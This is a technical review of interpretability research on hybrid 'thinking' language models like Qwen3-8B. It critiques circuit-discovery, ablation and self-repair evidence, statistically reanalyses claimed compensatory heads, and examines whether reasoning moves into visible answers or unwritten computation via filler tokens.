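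Newer methods may reduce the problem. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces CEAP, which found circuits at least as stable as EAP-IG's and about as faithful. The paper also found that different sentence templates for one task activate distinct circuits. If chat templates do too, some of the difference between Qwen3-8B's circuits may come from the prompt format. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.97 between runs with different random seeds, but for image classifiers.

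### Unrelated tasks share most of their circuits

Circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward layers can be stable across examples yet reveal little about a particular task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models, including Qwen3-4B, on six tasks such as addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions. For each example, they built a separate circuit from the top 10% of components. With EAP-IG, a median of 89% of a circuit's components appeared in the circuits for at least half of that task's examples.

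However, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Circuits found with EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had an index of only 0.23, so the circuit depended more on the method than on the task.

If circuits for unrelated tasks overlap this much, a large overlap between the thinking and non-thinking circuits is weak evidence that the two modes reason the same way, because both circuits may consist mostly of components the model needs for almost any text.

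This objection is weaker for attention heads, which are the subject of Park and colleagues' claim. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were feed-forward layers. Addition also had specialised components. When those found in its circuit but not in another task's circuit were removed, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. All six tasks had short answers, so the results may not hold for reasoning over thousands of tokens.

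### Setting heads to zero or to their average

Ablation can test whether a head matters without relying on its attribution score, but the result depends on what replaces the head's output. That output has a constant part, its average over many inputs, and a part that varies with the input. Suppose a head outputs 9, 10 and 11 on three prompts. Replacing these outputs with zero removes both parts and changes each output by about 10. Replacing them with their average, 10, keeps the constant part and changes each output by at most 1.

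Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a component's output, so later layers don't receive an unfamiliar zero, but it requires a suitable set of prompts to average over. In short sentences with a fixed format, the fifth word always has the same role, so researchers can take a separate average at each position. This is harder in long mathematical reasoning, where token 500 may be part of an equation in one response and part of a doubt about the method in another.

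Park and colleagues chose zero ablation partly because mean ablation barely separated two groups of heads in a pilot with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on the AMC. They replaced the outputs of five heads that had emerged in reasoning training with their averages, then did the same for five heads from the original model's circuit. Accuracy fell from about 60 to about 50 in both cases. They zeroed heads instead to find out what happens when a group is "completely turned off".

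This is a fair question, and they are careful to treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal. But the two groups in the pilot may have mattered equally, in which case mean ablation gave the right answer. Discarding mean ablation because it did not separate the groups assumes that the groups differ.

The choice between zeroing and mean ablation may make little difference for some tasks. When Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation, the drops in accuracy closely matched those from zeroing (a correlation of 0.97 for whole components). But their short prompts made it easy to calculate a suitable average, so the result may not hold for long reasoning.

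Park and colleagues removed no heads from Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, so for this model the choice affects only the evidence about the extra heads in non-thinking mode. Their claim that dedicated thinking heads are absent is therefore based only on the circuits.

### Specialisation that a list of heads cannot show

Even a complete and stable list of heads could miss other kinds of specialised components. Park and colleagues recognise that one head can have several functions. If a shared head performs one of them only inside think blocks, it may do so by writing to the residual stream in a separate direction, and a list of heads would not show that direction.

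Feed-forward layers are even harder to classify as a whole, since every token passes through all of them. They consist of thousands of neurons, and Li and Subramani found far more specialisation among neurons than among whole components. Removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29 points more than removing another task's neurons did. For whole components, the difference was 0.7 points. However, only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit appeared in at least half of the examples, so a search for thinking neurons might find a different set for every problem.

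In *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, Shao and Wu (2025) suggest that reasoning depends mainly on the output projection, the matrix in each attention layer that turns the heads' combined results into a vector for the residual stream. If they are right, researchers may need to compare the directions that heads write to, as well as which heads are active.

Specialisation could also lie in timing or connections. The same head might have one function at the start of a response and another just before the closing think tag, or it might send its output to different later heads in each mode. Park and colleagues found denser connections in thinking mode, which suggests that the same heads may work together differently.

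Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to separate functions that share a component. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that splits activations into many features, each active on only a few tokens. Park and colleagues judged this impractical for their main study because every checkpoint would need its own autoencoder. But they used existing autoencoders to compare Llama-3.1-8B with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and again saw attention in the first layer become more important. Their analysis treated the attention in each layer as a single block, so it could not identify individual heads, and they did not apply it to a hybrid model.

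Finer units may not be enough. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of such features in Gemma 2 2B were about as specific to a task as circuits made of neurons, and only slightly more consistent across examples.

### A stronger test

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they ask whether two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. Their strongest evidence is a double dissociation, which *Vocabulary and the Brain* (2016) illustrates with speaking and singing. Some people with brain damage can speak but not sing, and others with damage elsewhere can sing but not speak. If singing were harder than speaking, damage might often affect it first, but that would not explain why some people lose only speech.

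In a hybrid model, researchers would look for one set of components whose removal harms only thinking mode, and another whose removal harms only non-thinking mode. Neither Park and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3.

Li and Subramani's experiments offer a template. For each pair of circuits, they separated the components exclusive to each task from those common to both, then removed each of the three groups separately. But in Qwen3-8B this division would leave the thinking group empty, since Park and colleagues found no heads exclusive to the thinking circuit. The candidates would have to come from elsewhere, such as the heads that attend back to key sentences in models that always reason, or from a search over neurons or directions.

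Output length could make a shared component look dedicated to thinking. Suppose that removing a head causes a fatal error an average of once every 20,000 tokens in either mode. The model would avoid the error 45% of the time over 16,000 tokens of thinking, but 87% of the time over a direct answer of 2,700 tokens. Removing the head would do far more harm in thinking mode, even though the head does the same thing in both modes. Researchers could control for this by limiting the think block to the length of a direct answer, or by measuring the damage per token while the model reads the same text in both modes.

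The test also needs random sets of components for comparison, since removing many heads of any kind weakens a model. Li and Subramani matched their random sets by number and type of component. Matching by layer as well, as Bogdan and colleagues did, would be stricter. The model must solve enough of the problems in both modes for a drop in accuracy to be measurable. Qwen3-8B solves only about 17% of AIME problems in non-thinking mode, so its accuracy there can fall by at most about 17 points. Removing the block-reading heads might also change the mode, so researchers would need to check that the model still writes in the mode they are testing.

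Even a clear double dissociation would not prove that the modes use separate modules. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) notes that Plaut and Shallice produced one in 1993 in a small neural network that had no separate modules. With many possible sets of components to remove, a few will also show the pattern by chance, so researchers should choose the sets using one group of problems and test them on another.

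The test also requires a set of components whose removal harms only non-thinking mode, which some views of hybrid models don't predict. If direct answers use only part of the machinery for long reasoning, thinking mode could have dedicated components while non-thinking mode has none. Removing those components would then harm only thinking mode. With no set that does the reverse, the controls for length and difficulty would have to rule out the possibility that thinking mode is simply easier to disrupt.

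## Whether the extra heads in non-thinking mode compensate for missing thinking

Park and colleagues call the extra heads in Qwen3-8B's non-thinking circuit compensatory because they think the heads partly make up for the missing reasoning. But the model scored higher on four of five benchmarks with some of these heads disabled, and losing useful heads should lower scores.

### What would count as compensation

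Heads compensate for missing thinking if they contribute more with thinking off than with thinking on, and if the model does worse with thinking off when it loses them. For a group of heads $H$, the damage from removing the group in either mode is

$$D = A - A_{-H}$$

where $A$ is the intact model's accuracy in that mode and $A_{-H}$ is its accuracy without the group. The group compensates if $D_{\text{off}} > 0$ and $D_{\text{off}} > D_{\text{on}}$.

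Suppose removing ten heads lowers accuracy from 30% to 20% with thinking off, but only from 80% to 78% with thinking on. The heads compensate for missing thinking, because removing them hurts accuracy more when thinking is off. If accuracy fell by 10 points in both modes, the heads would be useful in general but not compensating for missing thinking. If removing them raised accuracy with thinking off, they would not be compensating, whatever happened with thinking on.

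### Self-repair in damaged networks

Language models can compensate after researchers damage them. In the best-known case, GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A few heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When researchers removed them, other heads that had contributed little before, called backup name movers, began to copy the name, and the model could often still answer. Later researchers found that when one layer loses its output, other layers can make up part of the loss. They called this the hydra effect.

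In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied the effect more systematically and found it noisy, with several causes. One cause is LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size before the model turns it into probabilities. If two heads each add 3 in the direction of "Mary" and the rest of the network adds 8 in another direction, the vector is (6, 8), its length is 10, and the share for "Mary" after rescaling is 0.6. Without one of the heads, the vector is (3, 8), its length is about 8.5, and the share is 0.35. It would have been 0.30 if LayerNorm had still divided by 10. The rescaling therefore recovers part of the loss even though no other head has changed what it does.

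In one test, Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output and found that LayerNorm amplified what remained on 91% of tokens when the replacement was the head's output on other text, on 99% when it was the head's average output, and on every token when it was zero. Park and colleagues also set heads to zero, so some of the apparent adjustment by other heads in their experiments could come from this rescaling.

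Another cause, easily mistaken for help from a backup, is that some heads and neurons lower the score of whatever the model is about to predict. Suppose an early head adds 3 to the score of "Mary", and a later head reacts by subtracting 2. When researchers remove the early head, the score is lower, so the later head subtracts only 0.5. Its contribution has risen by 1.5, which looks like compensation, but removing it too would raise the score of "Mary". A component counts as compensating only if removing it makes performance worse.

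*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both the backup response and the suppression in Pythia-410M, a small open model. The experiment removed ten retrieval heads one at a time. These heads find information in earlier text. As more of them were removed, the backup response grew and the suppression weakened, almost disappearing by the tenth.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure how strongly components act as backups. They remove the main components for a task and rank the others by how much more damage removing each one does than it did in the intact model. A head whose removal does 1 point of damage in the intact model and 9 points in the damaged one has a growth of 8. The ranking agreed with direct measurements of repair in 11 of 12 held-out cases. In all eight models outside the GPT-2 family, circuits completed with the components this method found did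 better than circuits completed with matched random ones. Researchers could apply the same measurement to Qwen3 by turning thinking off instead of removing the main components.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) raises a doubt about much of the earlier work. Researchers found backup name movers, the hydra effect and the opposing neurons by ablating something and then sorting components by how much they changed. Some components will nearly always change, whether or not the change repairs anything. Park and colleagues found their extra heads in a similar way, by turning thinking off and looking for heads that had become important.

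### Turning thinking off leaves the network intact

Self-repair is a limited guide to hybrid models because switching modes removes no component. In non-thinking mode, Qwen3-8B still has every head it uses in thinking mode, but it lacks the thousands of reasoning tokens it would otherwise have generated and could attend to.

The Qwen team also trained the model to answer directly, using examples with an empty think block, whereas no one trained GPT-2 small to work without its name movers. A head that matters mainly in direct answers may have learned that role in training. Its larger contribution would then be ordinary operation rather than compensation for missing thinking.

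Compensation in a hybrid model would mean that some heads do internally what the written reasoning would have done. Self-repair shows that when one component of a transformer is missing, others can take over some of its work. Separate evidence is needed to show whether any components also make up for missing reasoning text.

### Removing and halving the extra heads

Park and colleagues set the output of about 5 to 10 extra heads to zero in one condition and halved it in another. The table gives accuracy in percent.

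| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | 80.0 | 73.3 | 89.1 | 63.1 | 93.8 |
| Thinking off | 30.0 | 13.3 | 67.4 | 44.9 | 81.4 |
| Thinking off, extra heads removed | 36.6 | 20.0 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 83.6 |
| Thinking off, extra heads halved | 20.0 | 23.3 | 56.6 | 51.0 | 81.8 |

Only the AMC score falls when the extra heads are removed, as it would if they compensated for missing thinking. On the other four benchmarks, $D_{\text{off}}$ is negative. Park and colleagues infer that the model has too many active heads with thinking off, and that removing some of the confusing ones helps the others work.

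The results for halving do not fit this explanation well. Whether the heads hurt or help, halving them should have part of the effect of removing them, so the halved score should lie between the other two non-thinking scores. It does so only on MATH. On the 2024 AIME, the model solved two more problems with the heads removed and three fewer with them halved. A network can respond unevenly to such changes, but chance would also produce uneven scores like these.

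The test also removed only a small fraction of the extra heads, whose number Park and colleagues describe as enormous. If several heads do the same job, the remaining ones could continue it, and the test could fail to detect compensation by the whole group.

### How large the changes are

Park and colleagues write that they generated between 4 and 64 responses per problem and averaged the accuracy, but the scores in the table suggest they used only one. Each AIME has 30 problems, and all eight AIME scores correspond to a whole number of problems solved. Averaging four responses per problem would also allow fractional totals, such as 9.25 problems (30.8%). If totals ending in .0, .25, .5 and .75 were equally likely, all eight would be whole numbers about once in 65,000 times. They evidently did average elsewhere, since they report 8.33% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the 2024 AIME, which is two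 and a half problems.

With one response per problem, chance matters a great deal. The standard error of a score, a measure of how much it would typically vary by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

for accuracy $p$ on $N$ problems. For 30% of 30 problems, this is 8.4 percentage points. The difference between two scores varies more, because both contain chance. The next table assumes one response per problem and the sizes of the public test sets, which match the reported scores.

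| Benchmark | Problems | Solved by the intact model | Solved without the extra heads | Change in points | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 9 | 11 | +6.7 | 12 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 4 | 6 | +6.7 | 10 |
| AMC | 83 | 56 | 51 | −6.0 | 7 |
| GPQA | 198 | 89 | 98 | +4.5 | 5 |
| MATH | 500 | 407 | 418 | +2.2 | 2.4 |

Every change is smaller than its standard error. These standard errors are somewhat too high, because the formula treats each run as a new draw of problems when both runs used the same ones. But even if the true errors were half as large, every change would still be below two standard errors, the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously. Four of the five scores rose, but at least four would rise 19% of the time if each were equally likely to go up or down.

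Park and colleagues also did not remove random heads from Qwen3-8B, or heads that both modes share, as a control, so a real improvement might not be specific to the extra heads. Their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B make this a serious possibility. Removing about five reasoning heads raised its AMC score from 32.5% to 43.3%. Removing about five heads found only in the original model's circuit also raised it to 43.3%, and removing about five from a trivia circuit raised it to 37.3%. The distilled 7B model's score on the 2024 AIME also rose when any one of three groups of heads was removed.

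The experiment does not show that the extra heads compensate for missing thinking, and it is too imprecise to show that they do harm. A real loss of several points on the AIME could go undetected.

### More attempts at each problem

Park and colleagues reply to the apparent conflict with a second experiment. They argue that the extra heads add noise to a single answer but help the model find different solutions when it can try many times. To test this, they gave the model up to 64 attempts at each problem of the 2024 AIME and calculated pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct:

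$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses to a problem and $c$ is the number of correct ones. The bottom of the fraction is the number of ways to choose $k$ responses, and the top is the number of those choices that contain no correct response. If 1 of 4 responses is correct and $k$ = 2, three of the six possible pairs leave out the correct response, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The final score is the average over all problems.

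Pass@k can reveal variety that average accuracy doesn't show. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the others, while another has a 50% chance of solving each one. Both have an average accuracy of 50%. With two attempts per problem, the first model still solves 50%, but the second solves 75%.

The intact model kept a slight lead in pass@k as $k$ increased, while the versions with removed or halved heads found fewer new solutions. Park and colleagues compare this to models that reinforcement learning has limited to a few ways of solving problems. If the lead is real, the extra heads meet part of the definition of compensation, because the model does worse without them when it has many attempts.

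The evidence for this is limited too. At $k$ = 64, the score is the share of the 30 problems that the model solved at least once, so a single lucky answer adds 3.3 points, and a slight lead could be due to one or two problems. Removing heads might also make the model's next-token predictions more certain, which would make its responses more alike even if the heads had no special role in finding solutions. Researchers could check this by sampling more randomly from the version without the heads, and by removing random heads for comparison.

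The left end of the curve may be more informative than the right. At $k$ = 1, the formula reduces to $c/n$, the average accuracy over all responses. That average covers 1,920 answers (64 responses to each of 30 problems) and has a standard error of about 1 point. If the intact model already scores higher at $k$ = 1, removing the heads did not improve single answers on the 2024 AIME, and the rise from 9 to 11 problems was luck.

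Park and colleagues also report success@k, which checks whether any of the first $k$ responses the model generated is correct. If only the third of four responses is correct, success@2 is 0 and success@3 is 1. The version without the extra heads led at $k=1$ and $k=2$, and the intact model led after that. The version with halved heads was behind throughout. Park and colleagues take this to mean that having fewer heads makes the model more direct and efficient.

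But the model answers each time without memory of its earlier attempts, so the order of the responses is random. Success@k therefore estimates the same probability as pass@k from fewer responses. For $k$ = 2, it uses 60 responses while pass@2 uses all 1,920, so pass@k is more reliable where the two measures disagree. The early lead of the version without the extra heads adds little to the result in the main table.

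### Some extra heads may hold thinking back

If removing the extra heads does improve single answers, one possible explanation besides noise is that some of them are block-reading heads, which keep the model in non-thinking mode. Removing those heads would bring back some of the model's thinking behaviour, and with it some of the accuracy. This is an inference from combining the results of Park and colleagues with those of Zhu and colleagues, and neither group proposes it.

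Block-reading heads should appear only in the non-thinking circuit, since only the non-thinking prompt contains the empty block. The head counts in the two studies are also compatible. Park and colleagues removed 5 to 10 heads. Zhu and colleagues stopped about a dozen block-reading heads in the same model from reading the block, and the model's internal state moved more than halfway towards thinking mode on recorded text.

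If the explanation is right, higher accuracy should come with longer answers, because thinking behaviour takes up tokens. Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 90 AIME problems and moved it towards thinking mode in several ways without changing the prompt. Each time, accuracy rose and the answers got longer.

| Change to Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
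| None (two samples) | 18.9% | 2,700–2,800 |
| Add the think direction at a quarter of full strength | 20.0% | 3,600 |
| Add the think direction at half strength | 28.9% | 6,200 |
| Add the think direction at three-quarters strength | 46.7% | 9,200 |
| Insert the trained model's values in the think subspace | 30.0% | 4,500 |
| Apply 1.77 times the weight update from step 15 | 29.4% | 4,500 |

A gain of about 10 points came with answers that were 60% to 130% longer. If the extra heads had been suppressing thinking, a gain of 6 or 7 points after their removal should also come with clearly longer answers and more reflection words. Park and colleagues do not report answer length.

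Some of the results count against the explanation. Thinking mode solves many more AMC problems than non-thinking mode, so a partial return to thinking should have raised the AMC score, but the score fell. It should also have helped with many attempts as well as with one, but the intact model kept its lead in pass@k. Both results are weak evidence, for the same reasons the gains are. Setting a head to zero also does more than stop it from reading the block. L18H19 gives the block a quarter of its attention, so removing the head also removes whatever it does with the rest, and that loss could cancel some of the benefit.

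### Tests that would separate the explanations

The simplest check is to compare lists of heads, but Park and colleagues do not name the ones they removed from Qwen3-8B. The comparison would also have to account for numbering, because Zhu and colleagues count layers and heads from 1, while Park and colleagues apparently count from 0 (their lists for other models include L0H7 and L5H0). The three heads that attend most to the empty block, L4H23, L18H19 and L12H4 in Zhu and colleagues' numbering, would therefore be L3H22, L17H18 and L11H3 in Park and colleagues' numbering.

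Zhu and colleagues' top 5% contains 58 of the 1,152 heads, so ten heads chosen at random would include 0.5 of them on average, and three or more only about 1% of the time. An overlap of three or more would be good evidence that some of the extra heads read the block.

Measuring the answers would be just as easy. Liu and Honavar describe earlier work that used token counts and the density of reflective words to detect hidden thinking in non-thinking answers. The three explanations predict different combinations of accuracy and answer length when researchers remove the extra heads in non-thinking mode.

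| What the extra heads do | Accuracy without them | Answers without them |
|---|---|---|
| Compensate for missing thinking | Falls | No more reflective than before |
| Add noise | Rises | No more reflective than before |
| Hold thinking back | Rises | Longer and more reflective |

Answer length alone could mislead, because a damaged model may repeat itself until it runs out of tokens. Researchers should also count reflection words and finished answers. They could also limit answers to the intact model's usual length. If the gain then disappeared, it probably came from the additional text. According to Liu and Honavar, developers have used such length limits to suppress thinking in non-thinking mode.

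Attention knockout would be more precise than removing the extra heads, because it would only stop them from attending to the empty think block. If accuracy rose as much with knockout as with removal, the heads' effect on the mode would explain the gain. If it rose only with removal, noise would be a more likely explanation.

To test whether the extra heads compensate for missing thinking, researchers would have to remove the same heads in both modes, in larger groups and with many responses per problem. They could also vary how much reasoning is missing, since Qwen3 can answer from an incomplete think block. If the heads stand in for written reasoning, removing them should hurt performance most when the block is empty and less as it fills. Some of the extra heads may help performance while others hurt it, in which case removing them one at a time would show which are which.

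## Whether reasoning moves into the visible answer or continues unwritten

When the think block is empty, a hybrid model may also compensate by using the same heads as always to reason elsewhere. Asked for the product of 17 and 24, it can write "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so the answer is 408" in its visible answer, or it can compute 340 and 68 in its activations and write only "408". Written steps make the answer longer, but unwritten steps leave no trace in the text, so researchers test for them by checking what a model can solve when it has to answer at once, or by looking for the intermediate results inside the network.

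### Longer answers in non-thinking mode

In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked at how much reasoning appears in non-thinking answers by comparing Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model of similar size that only answers directly. The table gives accuracy and average tokens per response.

| | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 63.3%, 11,395 | 92.8%, 4,384 | 59.1%, 7,451 |
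| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 24.0%, 4,062 | 82.9%, 958 | 47.9%, 1,365 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.7%, 1,729 | 59.9%, 703 | 30.2%, 775 |

Much of the working has evidently moved into the visible text, since Qwen3-8B's non-thinking answers on the AIME are more than twice as long as the older model's. But little of it looks like a think block. The non-thinking answers contain 184 reflection words in total, compared with 12,184 in thinking mode. The scores are consistent with ten responses per problem, which would mean about 0.6 reflection words per non-thinking answer and 41 per thinking answer.

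Reflection doesn't guarantee a better result either. On a geometry problem about a triangle inscribed in a circle, Qwen3-8B wrote "Wait — this is not correct" in its non-thinking answer and still gave 51 as its answer. In thinking mode it found the correct answer, 113.

Wang, Yang and colleagues also used another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to check responses from Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B for reasoning outside the think block. It flagged 92% to 100% of the non-thinking answers. This criterion is easy to meet, because any worked solution counts and the sample prompt in the paper asks the model to reason step by step. The published results cover only the Qwen3 models, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct might well have been flagged as often. The results therefore confirm that the Qwen3 models write out steps in their non-thinking answers, but not that those steps leaked from thinking mode.

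The comparison also can't show how much the written steps help, because Qwen3-8B is a newer model with different training and may solve more problems at any answer length. On MATH, its answers are only 36% longer than those of the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, yet its score is 23 points higher. That gap is uncertain, since another table in the same paper gives the older model's score as 75.4% instead of 59.9%.

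### How training affects the written steps

A fairer comparison starts from one base model. Wang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 80,000 examples each. One was trained only on long reasoning, one only on direct answers, and the hybrid on a five-to-four mixture of the two.

| Model | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
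| Trained only to answer directly | 53.1% | 430 | 2.3% | 583 |
| Hybrid, non-thinking | 77.4% | 2,971 | 5.0% | 854 |
| Hybrid, thinking | 86.1% | 4,539 | 29.3% | 12,615 |
| Trained only to reason | 86.7% | 4,341 | 33.3% | 12,325 |

On MATH, the hybrid's non-thinking mode closes 72% of the accuracy gap between the model trained only to answer directly and the one trained only to reason. Its non-thinking answers are seven times as long as the direct model's and contain over 60% as many reflection words as its thinking mode produces. On the AIME, its non-thinking answers stay short, with a single reflection word across the whole evaluation, and accuracy hardly rises. The hybrid has the same weights in both tests, so whatever ability it gained from the reasoning examples was of little use on the AIME without written reasoning. But the AIME is also much harder, and a short answer might be enough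 for more of the MATH problems.

The group then looked for ways to keep non-thinking answers short. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on different mixtures and varied four things:

- **Amount of data.** They used between 20,000 and 140,000 examples, about half of each kind. With the largest set, Qwen's non-thinking answers on MATH averaged 776 tokens, close to the 609 of the model before training. Non-thinking accuracy stayed about the same throughout.
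- **Paired questions.** The training set could contain both a reasoned and a direct answer to each question, or take them from different questions. Different questions gave shorter direct answers. With 40,000 examples, accuracy differed by only about one point in either mode.
- **Share of direct answers.** Raising it moderately shortened non-thinking answers, with little effect on accuracy.
- **Order of training.** Training on reasoning first and adding the mixture afterwards worked much better than mixing from the start. With 20,000 examples, the average non-thinking answer fell from 2,214 to 870 tokens on MATH and from 5,654 to 1,847 on the AIME.

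The Qwen team also trained its largest models in this order. Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that it helps because long reasoning examples otherwise dominate the gradient, and the model learns less from the direct ones. In a second phase, the model only has to learn when to reason. They have not tested this explanation. It resembles the argument in *Path-Lock Expert* for separate feed-forward layers.

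The final recipe uses 140,000 examples in the two-phase order. Compared with mixed training on 80,000 examples, it cut non-thinking answers on MATH from 1,086 to 586 tokens and the number of reflection words from 5,917 to 522. Accuracy stayed at about 63%, so the model did not need the removed text on MATH.

On MMLU-STEM, the same change cut answers from 2,014 to 957 tokens, and accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6%. The paper describes the recipe as maintaining accuracy, which is true of MATH but not of this benchmark, where the additional text seems to have helped the model answer correctly. The recipes also differ in the amount and order of the training data, which may explain some of the 20-point drop.

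### Skipping the reasoning in a model that always reasons

Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, found that written steps in the answer can replace much of a think block, even in a model with no non-thinking mode. They prefilled the think block of one such model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model then wrote a step-by-step solution. This method removes the long search, with its doubts and changes of approach, but keeps the steps of the solution.

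On MiniF2F and ProofNet, two benchmarks of formal proofs, the model did as well without its usual reasoning as with it, and used 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On competition mathematics and coding, it solved fewer problems in a single attempt without the reasoning, but caught up when allowed many attempts. Qwen-32B-Instruct, which has the same architecture but no training in long reasoning, did significantly worse on the proofs, the AIME and the coding problems. The reasoning training therefore improved the solutions the model writes even when it skips the reasoning.

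Ma and colleagues also compared the two methods at equal token budgets, forcing the model to give a final answer when it reached the limit. With about 700 tokens on the 2023 AMC, the model scored 51.3% without its usual reasoning and 28.9% with it. With around 3,500 tokens, the usual reasoning did better when the model had one attempt but worse when it had two or more.

A tight token limit favours the shorter method because a think block that would have run to several thousand tokens has often not reached an answer after 700, whereas a direct solution may be nearly complete. Knowing which method gets further under a small limit is useful to people who pay by the token, but the result doesn't show that thinking is useless when the model has enough tokens to finish.

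The saved tokens can instead go to parallel attempts. The model writes several short solutions at once, and a selection rule picks an answer by voting, weighted by the model's confidence in each one. With a limit of 3,500 tokens per attempt, the model scored 50.0% on the 2024 AIME without the usual reasoning and 46.7% with it, a difference of one problem. On OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems, parallel short solutions scored 55.8%, while a single full-length reasoning response scored 54.1% and took nine times as long. For formal proofs, a program can check each attempt, so only one needs to succeed, and the short method matched full reasoning with a quarter of the tokens.

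Ma and colleagues found that skipping the search did not consistently change the average variety of solutions. It only made the variety more even from one problem to the next. Greater average variety therefore doesn't seem to explain why skipping the search has an advantage across many attempts.

Because this model is not a hybrid, the findings apply to Qwen3 only by analogy. Qwen3-8B has learned to answer after an empty thinking block, but it still loses most of its AIME score in single attempts. In both cases the model keeps writing steps after the block closes, so neither case measures how much it can do without them.

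### Answering at once

Researchers exclude written steps by making the model answer immediately after the question. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) did this in *Reading Between the Dots* with DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open-weight models without training for long reasoning. They also tested Kimi K2.5, a later model with reasoning training, by starting its response with an empty think block.

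One task is to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Another is to solve a small system of equations, such as finding 3da − 79 when ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21. A person would write down 102, 81 and 243 before reaching 164, but the model had to give the answer directly.

In a second condition, the prompt contained filler tokens between the question and the answer, such as a row of dots or the numbers 1 to 50. Filler carries no information about the problem, but the model processes every token through all its layers, so each filler token gives it another position at which to compute. The table shows accuracy first without filler, then with it.

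| Model | One fact plus a number | Sum of two facts | Last letter of a name | System of equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% → 72% | 21% → 24% | 61% → 70% | 31% → 61% |
| Kimi K2 | – | 27% → 36% | 69% → 75% | 18% → 36% |
| Kimi K2.5, empty think block | – | 39% → 48% | – | 31% → 46% |

The last row comes closest to a hybrid model with thinking off. Kimi K2.5 solved 31% of the equation problems without writing any steps, and about 1.5 times as many when it was given meaningless filler tokens. When shown examples and told not to reason in words, it wrote the filler itself in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, 25 counting tokens raised its score on the equations from 28.7% to 45.8%.

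Filler placed before the question did not help, which is consistent with the model using filler to work on the question. Scrambled sequences helped less than orderly ones. The effect is not universal, since a 480-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

The benefit also varied widely in other tests. Brauer and colleagues cite earlier work by Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda tested 13 recent models on three tasks with 1,000 problems each and found gains of up to 13 points (*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, 2026). Which filler helped depended on the model, the task and the number of examples in the prompt. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025),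 filler such as spaces and full stops raised smaller open models' scores on multiple-choice questions by up to 12.4 points, and the smallest models usually gained most.

The kind of problem matters even more than the filler. Qwen3.5-397B multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 90.6% of the time without written steps, but Baherwani and colleagues measured almost 0% on problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations, with or without filler. The architecture may explain this. A model can compute the partial products of a multiplication in parallel, but each nested operation needs the result of the one before, and the number of layers limits how many such steps fit into one pass. Writing a result down turns it into a token that the next pass can use from the first layer. A filler dot gives the model more room for parallel computation, but it can't carry a result back to the first layer,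 because it is the same dot whatever the model has computed.

However, gains from filler are not always evidence of unwritten reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507, the separate non-thinking version of a Qwen3 hybrid, and found that filler still improved multiplication when the filler tokens could not attend to anything earlier in the prompt. Those tokens could not have worked on the question, so they must have helped in another way, perhaps by changing where later tokens attend. In Qwen3.5-397B, using lists of animals or fruits as filler cut accuracy to nearly zero, and the model wrote long outputs instead of following the short answer format. Such filler seems to alter how the model responds as well as how much it can compute.

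### Recalled answers that look like reasoning

A correct immediate answer may also require no reasoning. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could recall 1984 and then the host, or it could guess because it has often seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together. The researchers therefore exclude questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in the training text.

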